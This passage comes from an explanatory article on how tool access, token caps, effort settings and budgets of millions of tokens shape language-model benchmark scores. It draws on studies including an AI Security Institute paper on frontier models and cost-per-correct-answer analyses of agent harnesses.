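Part of that harm came from wasted turns. In 17% to 68% of the runs on financial tables, four of the models kept calling the empty tools until they had no calls left. The token budget was also small, at 1,024 for financial tables and 1,536 for mathematics, and calls used up tokens that could have gone into reasoning. The harm might well be smaller with the much larger budgets of current reasoning models.

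Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that models do not always use the tools they are given. They posed each question in five wordings. On the network questions, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. The main cause of the difference was a request to give only the answer. When the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt, all six models got at least 98% of the molecule questions right under the same wordings. A model can therefore score low with tools because it did not call them, even if it could have used their results.

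A tool can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions that needed no tool, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but 63.5% when they had a related but useless tool, such as an astronomical data lookup for the planet question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer, a device that measures wind speed, without tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

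Some models were barely affected. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present, and GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, so much of the loss came from how the model interpreted its instructions. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Still, the result shows that a tool's description in the prompt can change a score even when no tool is involved in the answer. A comparison of scores with and without tools therefore combines this effect with the effect of using the tools.

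### Tools for looking at images

Image tools, by contrast, can supply information the model missed at first, for example by cropping or enlarging part of a picture or measuring it with code. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They presented each puzzle both as text, with a number for each colour, and as an image.

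Python did not help the models when the puzzles were presented as text. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% without it and 75.6% with it at medium effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and 60.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2% and 55.0%. When the puzzles were presented as images, Python raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%, while the other two models gained less than two percentage points. The models had trouble seeing the size of the grid and often used image-processing libraries to work it out.

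The results for o3 also show that tools can change how much extra reasoning helps. Without Python, its accuracy on images was about the same at low effort (6.7%) and medium effort (5.6%). With Python, accuracy rose from 18.1% at low effort to 29.2% at medium, and o3 spent most of the additional effort on running more code. An evaluator who tested o3 only without tools would have concluded that more tokens do not help on this task.

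Other experiments found that image tools contribute less than their frequent use suggests. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* examined DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two small agents trained to write image-processing code as they reason. The researchers ran each agent as released and again with an instruction to reason in text only. DeepEyesV2 generated 445 tokens per question with tools, 8% more than the 413 it generated without them. Thyme generated 272 with tools, 5% more than its 259 without. A third model, which the researchers trained on similar data but without tool calls, generated 275.

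Removing tools from DeepEyesV2 lowered its accuracy from 41.5% to 33.1% on one test of real-world images but raised it from 37.8% to 43.1% on a test of mathematics with diagrams. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the run with tools corrected an error from the text-only run in 9.3% of cases and introduced a new one in 9.4%. Many of the calls did nothing useful. For example, when asked what a glove in a photo was made of, an agent wrote code that only loaded and displayed the photo again.

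These researchers, too, tested a version that kept the tool calls but removed their results. They also tested one that kept the results but removed the calls. For DeepEyesV2, the version with only the calls was closer to the full version in which questions it got right and wrong. The opposite was true for Thyme. Writing the code may therefore affect an agent's reasoning even when nothing comes back, much as writing out a plan might. Both agents had learned to work with tools, so the text-only instruction put them in an unfamiliar situation. That should make the tools look more useful than they are, but the benefit was still small.

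An average gain can also come from a small share of the questions. In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) found that a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from an average of 57.2% to 63.3% on seven image tests when it could crop and enlarge the images. But after repeated runs with and without tools, they classified at most 12.4% of the questions in any test as clearly benefiting. They then trained the model to avoid redundant calls, and it made 12% fewer calls than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, at about the same accuracy.

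### Counting the failures

The studies so far mostly report tokens per attempt, which can mislead if tools also change how often the model succeeds. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this by running three open models both directly, as a single response without tools, and inside three popular harnesses. On AIME 2026, the OpenCode harness reduced the output tokens of Qwen3.5-27B by 24.6% but took 49.6% longer. The time difference is only a rough guide, because the recorded time includes running the tools and waiting for the model, and the researchers did not fully match the server load between runs. It does show that a run with fewer tokens is not always faster.

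All three harnesses lowered Qwen's scores on all five question-answering tests. In the direct run on GPQA Diamond, Qwen answered 159 of 198 questions correctly. With each harness, it solved between 8 and 13 questions that it had missed in the direct run, but missed between 18 and 36 that it had solved. The ZeroClaw harness improved Gemma 4 31B's scores on all five tests, so the effect depends on the combination of model and harness.

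Zhou and colleagues therefore divide all output tokens, including those from failed attempts, by the number of correct answers, which equals tokens per attempt divided by accuracy. On 587 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma with OpenCode used 0.6% fewer output tokens per attempt than Gemma alone. But it got 140 answers right instead of 164, about 15% fewer, so it used 16.5% more tokens per correct answer. Using fewer tokens per attempt lowers the tokens per correct answer only if the percentage drop in tokens is larger than the percentage drop in correct answers.

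The OpenClaw harness used 63.9% more tokens per correct answer than Gemma alone, even though its successful attempts were shorter than Gemma's. Failed attempts accounted for 89.8% of its output, and the longest tenth of attempts accounted for 62.2% without producing a single correct answer. An evaluator who averaged token use over successful attempts only would have ranked OpenClaw as more efficient than Gemma alone.

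Zhou and colleagues also kept the harness and removed only the tools, which comes closer to isolating the tools' effect. They did this by deleting the tool descriptions and related instructions from the prompt. On AIME 2026, with four attempts at each of 30 problems, Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode got 104 of 120 attempts right with tools and 116 without them. But it solved all 30 problems at least once with tools and only 29 without. Across two models and two tests, removing the tools raised accuracy in three of four cases in OpenCode and lowered it in three of four in ZeroClaw. So even for the same model, tools have no single effect that one could subtract from a score.

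### Reading a release table

Developers often publish a model's scores with and without tools side by side. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported 40% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 53% with tools, including web search and code execution. Anthropic noted that the runs with tools could use up to three million total tokens, but it did not list how many tokens the model used in either condition.

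The 13-point difference between these scores combines several effects that the experiments above separate. Besides search results and executed code, the harness gives the model more turns and may let it run much longer, and the tool descriptions may change how it approaches questions that need no tool. Without token counts, a reader cannot tell whether the model did better with the same number of tokens or because it could use more.

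It is also hard to predict whether tools will raise or lower the number of tokens a model uses. The larger Qwen3 models often used fewer tokens with tools on the Boolean formulas, as theory predicts for long calculations. Tools tend to add tokens when a model needs several attempts to get its program right, or when it keeps calling a tool that doesn't help. Humanity's Last Exam probably contains questions of all these kinds.

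The safest approach is therefore to treat the with-tools score and the no-tools score as results of two different systems that share a model. Comparing one developer's score with tools to another's without them is even less reliable, because the models differ too. Even two scores with tools are comparable only if the tools, the harness and the limits are similar. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend publishing how often each model called its tools and how many runs ended at a limit. Zhou and colleagues' measure would add the tokens spent per correct answer, including tokens spent on failed attempts.

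## Experiments that change or equalise the token budget

Giving a model tools usually changes how much it writes, so experiments with tools cannot show how much of a score comes from tokens alone. To measure this, researchers keep the model and questions the same and vary only the amount of text. They cap the output, change the effort setting, or give rival methods the same total number of tokens.

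### How a cap turns into a score

A cap affects only the runs that would have gone past it. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, therefore split a model's accuracy under a cap into two parts:

accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × t

Here F is the share of runs that finish within the cap, c is the accuracy of those runs, and t is the accuracy of the rest. Unfinished runs often contain no answer, so t tends to be low.

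A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on F. Model A reasons briefly, model B reasons at length, and the grader marks every unfinished run as wrong, so t is zero.

| | Finished at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy of finished runs | Score at 4,000 | Finished at 32,000 tokens | Score at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 40% | 85% | 34% | 98% | 83% |

A leads by more than 32 points at 4,000 tokens, and B leads by 13 points at 32,000. A is therefore the better choice when the limit is 4,000 tokens per question, but the scores at 32,000 are the ones to use for judging which model can solve more problems. If A finishes all its runs and gets roughly 70% right, B overtakes it once B finishes about 82% of its own, because B gets 85% of its finished runs right and 82% of 85% is roughly 70%.

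The example simplifies by keeping c constant. In practice, c usually falls as the cap rises, because the runs that finish early are mostly on easier problems and a higher cap lets more runs on harder problems finish.

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The grader also marked 31.8% of the unfinished runs as right, because it used the last number in the text when it found no clear answer. The formula weights each group's accuracy by its share of the runs, giving 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which necessarily matches the observed score. The formula is more useful for forecasting. In 20 trials, predictions of accuracy at different caps, based on random samples of 50 problems, had a typical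 error of about 3.5 percentage points.

With reasoning off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same 512-token cap and wrote 152 tokens on average, compared with 460 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, it caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. Nearly every reasoning run that finished was correct, but someone who tested the model only at 512 tokens might conclude that reasoning makes it much worse at arithmetic.

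Raising the token cap can also reverse the order on harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% without reasoning and 54.8% with it at a cap of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096, the scores were 68.6% and 71.0%. A 2.4-point lead on 500 problems could be due to chance, but chance could not explain why the 13.6-point deficit disappeared. The lower cap also reduced accuracy most on the difficult problems. In a separate run with reasoning on and a cap of 2,048, the model solved 81.4% of the easiest problems and 21.6% of the hardest, so a low cap makes the score depend mostly on easy questions.

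A token cap can make a stronger model look weaker. With reasoning on and a 512-token cap, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K and the newer Qwen3.5-27B only 18.4%, because just 0.7% of the 27B model's runs finished. With reasoning off, the 27B model was slightly ahead, at 95.5%. The change from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 is a likelier cause of the capped result than the number of parameters, since Qwen3.5-9B is hardly larger than Qwen3-8B and scored only 15.5%. Nie and colleagues, however, interpret the result as an effect of size.

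### Six models from a thousand tokens to no limit

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, applied the same idea to six larger models. They gave each model 1,288 mathematics questions and let it write up to 256,000 tokens per answer. This was effectively no limit for these questions, though some agent tests allow millions of tokens. For each of a series of lower budgets, they then marked every longer answer as wrong. The table gives most of these budgets, and its last column gives the average output without a limit.

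| Model | 1K | 2K | 8K | 16K | 32K | No limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.1% | 7.8% | 38.5% | 55.9% | 80.0% | 92.2% | 18,099 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9% | 31.1% | 73.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 4,844 |
| Hunyuan 3 | 22.4% | 35.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 81.5% | 89.6% | 12,384 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.6% | 27.7% | 60.2% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 8,619 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.4% | 10.6% | 49.6% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 12,125 |
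| Step-3.5-Flash | 25.8% | 40.9% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 87.3% | 13,907 |

The six models score within five points of each other without a token limit, but 35 points separate the best from the worst at 8,000 tokens. Qwen3.6 Plus ranks first without a limit and last at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the reverse is true of Step-3.5-Flash. Gemini 3 Flash leads at the budgets in between. Without a limit, it scores less than a point below Qwen3.6 Plus, a gap too small to matter on 1,288 questions, and uses about a quarter as many tokens.

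Token limits lower scores most on the hardest test. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.6 Plus fell from 90% to zero on AIME 2025 but still scored 64.8% on MATH-500.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models with a lower average token use hold up better under a budget. That fits Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus, but not Step-3.5-Flash, which used about 60% more tokens than Qwen3-Next-80B yet beat it at every budget up to 8,000 tokens. Step-3.5-Flash averaged 4,502 tokens on MATH-500 and 31,432 on AIME, so a few very long runs raised its average while many of its answers stayed short. In the formula, a score under a cap depends on F, the share of runs below the cap, and two models with the same average can have very different shares. Predicting a model's score at a given cap therefore requires the distribution of its token counts.

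### Effort settings

An effort setting need not cut any run off, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance how many tokens it will use.

Moon ran a controlled comparison of two requests to Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with five calls per problem for each request. One request set effort to high, and the other omitted the setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort and adjusts the amount of reasoning automatically in both cases. The two requests should therefore have been equivalent.

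| | High effort stated | Setting left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Average cost per call | 8.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Median cost per call | 4.2 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Cost per correct answer | 8.7 cents | 7.7 cents |

The accuracy difference is 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +4.7. This is consistent with no effect, a small loss, or a gain that some buyers would pay for. Both requests also solved more than 90% of problems, which leaves little room for improvement. The cost difference has an interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents, which excludes zero. That is surprising for two requests with the same documented setting.

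Stating the setting may change something the documentation doesn't mention. Moon also points out that the high-effort call always came first in the queue, so a change in the service between calls could have affected the result. A few expensive runs also contribute heavily to the difference in average cost. On one problem, the request with high effort stated produced four wrong answers for less than a tenth of a cent each and one correct answer for 39 cents. That call accounts for about a quarter of the difference. With the setting left out, all five answers to this problem were cheap and wrong.

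If the documentation is right, Moon's study shows that two batches of calls at the same setting can differ by about 15% in average cost. It does not test what a buyer gains by moving from low to high effort. Moon did compare the two effort levels for GPT-5.4 mini on five problems. The model solved four at each setting, at an average cost of 1.0 cent for low effort and 4.1 cents for high, but five problems are far too few to show whether the extra spending helps.

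In a larger study, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, allowing 1,024 reasoning tokens at the low setting and 8,192 at medium, plus 4,096 tokens for the answer. Switching reasoning from off to medium raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Increasing the reasoning allowance eightfold, from low to medium, added between 0.5 and 2.1 percentage points in the four model families where the researchers could compare the two settings.

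The small gains are unsurprising because the models used little of the larger allowance. At the medium setting, they averaged 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, which was 7 to 20% of the limit and only 342 to 788 more than at the low setting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model reasoned eight times as long. The models may also have reached the limit on some hard questions, which the averages would not show.

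Preet and colleagues found that when they requested no reasoning, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each of those. They therefore excluded GPT-5 from their estimate of what reasoning adds. An evaluator who relied on the setting alone would have used a baseline that included some reasoning and reported the difference from it as the full effect of reasoning.

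### Equal budgets for rival methods

Many methods are meant to get better reasoning from the same model, for example by having it criticise its own answer or debate with copies of itself. These methods usually generate more text than a single answer, so part of their advantage may come from the extra tokens. Researchers can check this by giving a simple method the same token budget.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning strategies at similar token budgets. Self-consistency, a simple method in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen, often beat more elaborate strategies. Debate between several copies of a model, and a method in which the model reflects on its failures, could even get worse with a larger budget. Much of the reported progress had apparently come from using more tokens.

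In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. By adjusting the method to the difficulty of each question, they needed only about a quarter of the compute to match the usual approach of picking the best of many samples. In another test, with compute held equal, a small model given extra inference compute could beat a model 14 times its size on questions the small model sometimes solved without the extra compute. The larger model did better on the hardest questions. These experiments used models from before the current generation of reasoning models, so the exact ratios are mainly of historical interest.

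*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long reasoning is worth the tokens it uses. The researchers made a reasoning model skip its reasoning by filling in that part of the response for it. With a budget of about 700 tokens on a school mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without reasoning and 28.9% with it. Skipping the reasoning helped most at low budgets, where a cap cuts off much of the reasoning. It also left room for several parallel attempts, which made it more competitive on pass@k.

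The results of Nie and colleagues on MATH-500 allow a similar comparison at somewhat higher budgets. All four rows use Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Output tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One run without reasoning, cap of 4,096 | 684 | 68.6% |
| One run with reasoning, cap of 4,096 | 2,567 | 71.0% |
| Five runs without reasoning, majority vote | 2,685 | 76.6% |
| Split budget, strengthened version | 2,645 | 78.8% |

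In the split-budget method, the model first tries to answer without reasoning. If that attempt doesn't finish, the model reasons up to a cap, and a separate call with its own allowance turns the reasoning into an answer, even if the reasoning is incomplete.

One run with reasoning beats one run without it by 2.4 points but uses almost four times as many tokens. When the model spends those tokens on five short attempts and a vote instead, the vote beats the reasoning run by 5.6 points. The split-budget method scores 2.2 points higher than the vote, but the difference is not statistically significant. It solved 51 problems that the vote missed and missed 40 that the vote solved. Its answering call also takes the earlier reasoning as input, and counting that text again brings the method to 3,931 tokens per problem, so the budgets are no longer equal.

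The vote's lead over long reasoning holds only near this budget. Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on the same 500 problems, with a cap of 8,192 tokens. It averaged 4,412 tokens and scored 89.2%, well above any method in the table. The two studies sampled answers differently, but the difference is probably too small to explain the 18-point gain over the run capped at 4,096. A result reported "at equal tokens" is therefore incomplete without the number of tokens.

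Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reason more concisely, and it outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro at a similar average token count but lost when Gemini had a larger budget. On four mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B scored 62.7% with an average of 1,476 tokens, and Gemini scored 54.4% with 1,586. But the prompt had told Gemini to think for at most 2,048 tokens, while Qwen3-8B could write up to 8,192. When the researchers let Gemini use 8,192 tokens too, its score rose to 88.0% and its average output to only 2,581 tokens.

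The two averages behind that win were also not comparable, because the small model's average gives each of the four tests equal weight and Gemini's gives each question equal weight. With every question weighted equally, the small model scored about 70%. That put it about 16 points ahead of Gemini at the lower budget, a larger lead than reported, and more than 17 points behind at the higher one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the original comparison did not match the budgets properly, and they present the small model's low price as its main advantage.

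Elaborate prompts have also lost most of their advantage. Preet and colleagues compared a direct question with seven other ways of prompting. On eight model configurations without built-in reasoning, five prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or similar work raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant differences among the five. On four configurations that reason by themselves, none of these five changed accuracy by more than about half a point, and a prompt that had the model write a background document first lowered it by about three points. The researchers did not equalise token use, so the gains on the models without built-in reasoning may come partly from longer answers.

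Whether several agents outperform one depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, using standardised tools and token budgets. On a financial task that splits into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. This is probably because agents that share a budget have to use part of it for messages to each other, and dividing the work makes up for that only if the parts can proceed separately.

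### Whether a cap is fair

One objection to all low-cap results is that they penalise reasoning models for working at length, as developers trained them to do, by stopping them halfway through a method that would have succeeded. The same objection came up in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

Zeng and colleagues provide good evidence for the objection. When they capped Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, its average over four mathematics tests fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its runs hit the cap. After they trained the same model to reason more concisely, it scored 61.0% with an average of 1,886 tokens. The trained version could still exceed 2,048 tokens on individual problems, and training changes a model in other ways. Even so, a model of this size can evidently solve most of the problems that the original failed because of the cap, using about that many tokens.

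The usual reply is that users face token limits too. Nie and colleagues argue that whoever runs a model has to set the limit before knowing how long the reasoning will be, because every additional token takes time and money. On this view, a model that needs 10,000 tokens for a task with a limit of 2,000 has failed, even if it might have succeeded with a higher limit.

The reply is convincing when the cap in the test resembles the cap in use. A company whose customers won't wait longer than a few seconds learns something useful from a test at 1,000 tokens. But few people would run a current reasoning model on competition mathematics with 512 tokens, and OpenAI advises reserving at least 25,000. A low-cap score fairly describes how a model performs under that cap, but a ranking is misleading if it presents the score as a measure of what the model can do.

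Nie and colleagues also tried to make the cap more generous to reasoning by reserving 256 of 512 tokens on GSM8K for the answer, so that reasoning could not crowd it out. Accuracy stayed at 56.0%, compared with 87.0% for answers without reasoning at half the budget. They conclude that short reasoning is of poor quality. However, the average length and the share of runs that reached the limit were also the same to the last digit with and without the reserve. It would be odd for a real change to leave all three figures the same, so the reserve may not have worked as intended.

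The paper's other tests are more informative. In one, the model reasoned for 256 tokens on GSM8K, and a separate call then used the unfinished reasoning to produce an answer. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, which is better than with a shared cap but still below the 87.0% without any reasoning. On 106 hard MATH-500 problems with 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the same step raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%. Unfinished reasoning can therefore be useful, and a benchmark that doesn't let the model answer from it will understate what the model had worked out.

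Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, fit the problems to the model's output limit. Their benchmark generates puzzles of adjustable size and excludes any whose shortest solution is too long for that limit. It also keeps 15% of the limit free for reasoning and flags answers that come close to the limit. For the Tower of Hanoi, they treat eight discs, whose moves take about 3,060 tokens to list, as a safe maximum for a model that can write 32,000 tokens.

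Giving a model only puzzles whose shortest solution fits its token limit prevents it from failing just because the answer is too long. The model may still run out of room for its reasoning, because the length of the shortest solution is a poor guide to how many tokens the model needs to find it. Models with different limits may also get puzzles of different difficulty. A model with a limit of 128,000 tokens, for example, could get puzzles with ten discs, while a model with a lower limit might get only smaller ones. Comparing the two would require using only the puzzle sizes that both received.

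### Telling the model about the limit

How fair a cap is also depends on whether the prompt states it. An experimenter can state the limit in the prompt, impose it without notice, or let the model finish and cut the text afterwards. An unstated limit shouldn't change what the model writes before reaching it, so the last two methods should give nearly the same score, apart from random variation and the way the grader treats unfinished text.

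In Zeng and colleagues' tables, applying a token limit after runs finished gave nearly the same score as stopping them at the limit. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 27.7% when they let it finish and then marked every output over 2,048 tokens wrong, and 28.3% in a separate run whose outputs stopped at 2,048 tokens, with no limit mentioned in the prompt. Applying the limit afterwards also takes less compute, because one set of long runs gives the score at every lower budget, and it prevents chance differences between separate runs from distorting the curve.

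A model's score under a token cap also depends on how unfinished runs are graded. When Zeng and colleagues capped Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, essentially all of its runs on the AMC, another school mathematics competition, hit the limit, yet 32.5% of them were marked correct, presumably because the unfinished text already contained the answer. If the researchers had marked every run over the limit as wrong, as they did in the sweep of six models, the score would have been close to zero. The value of t in the formula therefore depends on the grader as well as on the model.

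A limit that the model knows about is a different test, because the model can plan for it, as GPT-5.2 did successfully on two of Tomlinson and colleagues' tasks. But a model can also ignore the instruction or fail to keep to it. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.4% without a limit, 31.1% when its finished runs were cut at 2,048 tokens, and 35.1% when the prompt told it to think for at most 2,048 tokens. With that prompt, it averaged 2,039 tokens on AIME, which suggests that nearly all of those runs ended at a hard limit despite the instruction. Telling the model about the limit thus recovered about 4 of the 60 points it had lost when its runs were cut.

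## Frontier models tested with budgets of millions of tokens

A limit of a few thousand tokens can decide a model's score on school mathematics. An agent that repairs software or attacks a simulated network can use millions of tokens on one task, and evaluators have to guess how many are enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much results depend on that guess. The researchers let models use between 5 and 100 million total tokens per run and recorded when each success came.

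### The set-up

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in the same harness on five benchmarks. AISI had already collected data under similar conditions on two cyber benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other. The combined data covers 12 models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Limit per run (total tokens) |
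|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without multiple choice | 100 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard: medical conversations, graded against doctors' checklists | 100 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million |
| Capture-the-flag: finding a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a test system | 71 | 50 million |
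| The Last Ones: a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

These limits are less enormous than they sound, because the token total includes repeated reading and grows quickly over many turns. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro cap runs at 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these caps into about 473,000 tokens for 50 turns and 16 million for 250, which is about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

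No model in the study could hold millions of tokens in its context window, so whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something quite different. The run ended if a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

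The researchers ran every task in the main experiment ten times. In the five runs without feedback, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it learned whether its answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct answer. The cyber runs all had feedback.

Each model call allowed at most 16,000 reasoning tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the models also had no tools, so they could use a larger budget mainly by submitting more answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would do on these two benchmarks if they could reason for much longer in a single call.

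### How the curve is built

For each run, the researchers recorded the best score of any submission and how many total tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Suppose a model tries a task five times. Three runs submit a correct answer, after 0.4, 0.9 and 3 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve for this task starts at zero, rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 0.9 million and 60% at 3 million, and then stays flat. Averaging over all tasks and runs gives the accuracy-token curve for the benchmark.

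One batch of long runs therefore gives the score at every lower budget. Zeng and colleagues got their scores similarly, by truncating finished runs. The score can never fall as the budget grows, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

### What the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own limit with scores at a typical published budget. The table gives the average gain across the six models, combining results with and without feedback. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

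| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested limit | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The researchers count Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks that gain little beyond typical budgets, but the gain is small mainly because the limit of 10 million tokens is not much higher than the typical budget of 7.3 million. Relative to the increase in budget, scores rise faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

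The figure of 7.3 million tokens is also high for a typical budget. Terminal-Bench limits the time per task, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research, starts from one million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the curves of score against tokens are nearly flat. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, but on the capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still improving at 50 million. Evaluators often report the score at which the curve levels off, but METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, points out that this score doesn't exist if the curve never levels off.

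The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam should be interpreted with some caution. They varied greatly between models, and each of the 12 FrontierMath problems is worth 8.3 points, so an average gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems per model. The problems are public, and the researchers note that the newer models may have seen some in training.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the reference budget is unclear. The paper gives it as 64,000 output tokens in some places and 64,000 total tokens in others, and the published limits it is based on are in output tokens. A model that submits several answers also rereads its earlier ones as input, so 64,000 output tokens correspond to more than 64,000 total tokens. If the true equivalent were 128,000 total tokens, the gain would shrink by about two points at the curve's average slope but would still be substantial.

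### More thinking or more guesses

A larger budget let the models make more submissions and do more work on each. McFadyen and colleagues separately measured how much the score rose from a run's first submission to its best.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain with feedback | Runs without feedback that used up their tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 1.9% |
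| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 7.9% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 34.5% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 5.8% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the gain from a larger budget seems to come from extra guesses. The models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the possible gain from resubmitting, and the researchers say these long runs consist largely of many short attempts. Feedback prompts a model to keep looking. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Feedback produced a statistically clear increase in the final success rate only on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

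Resubmitting added more than 12 points on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The useful resubmissions came early, within the typical budget, and extra tokens beyond it added almost nothing. The study's reference scores therefore already include several submissions, whereas most published evaluations that state a rule allow only one. This means the study's full protocol differs from ordinary practice by more than the 0.3 points suggest.

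The last column shows that the models rarely used their full token budget. On every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A flat curve at 10 million tokens therefore often means that the model had nothing new to submit. A harness that made the model check its work or start over might get more out of the same budget, and McFadyen and colleagues warn against attributing weak gains to the benchmark itself.

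### Where newer models improved

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models never solved, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes more of them within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues separated these as follows:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes a single lucky success.
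- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it takes to solve a task within reach.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach.

They then estimated how each changes with a model's release date. The table shows the difference these estimates imply between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability |
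|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability rather than efficiency. Reach and reliability did improve more consistently, but tokens per solved task fell by 75% on the cyber tasks, which is a substantial part of the progress there.

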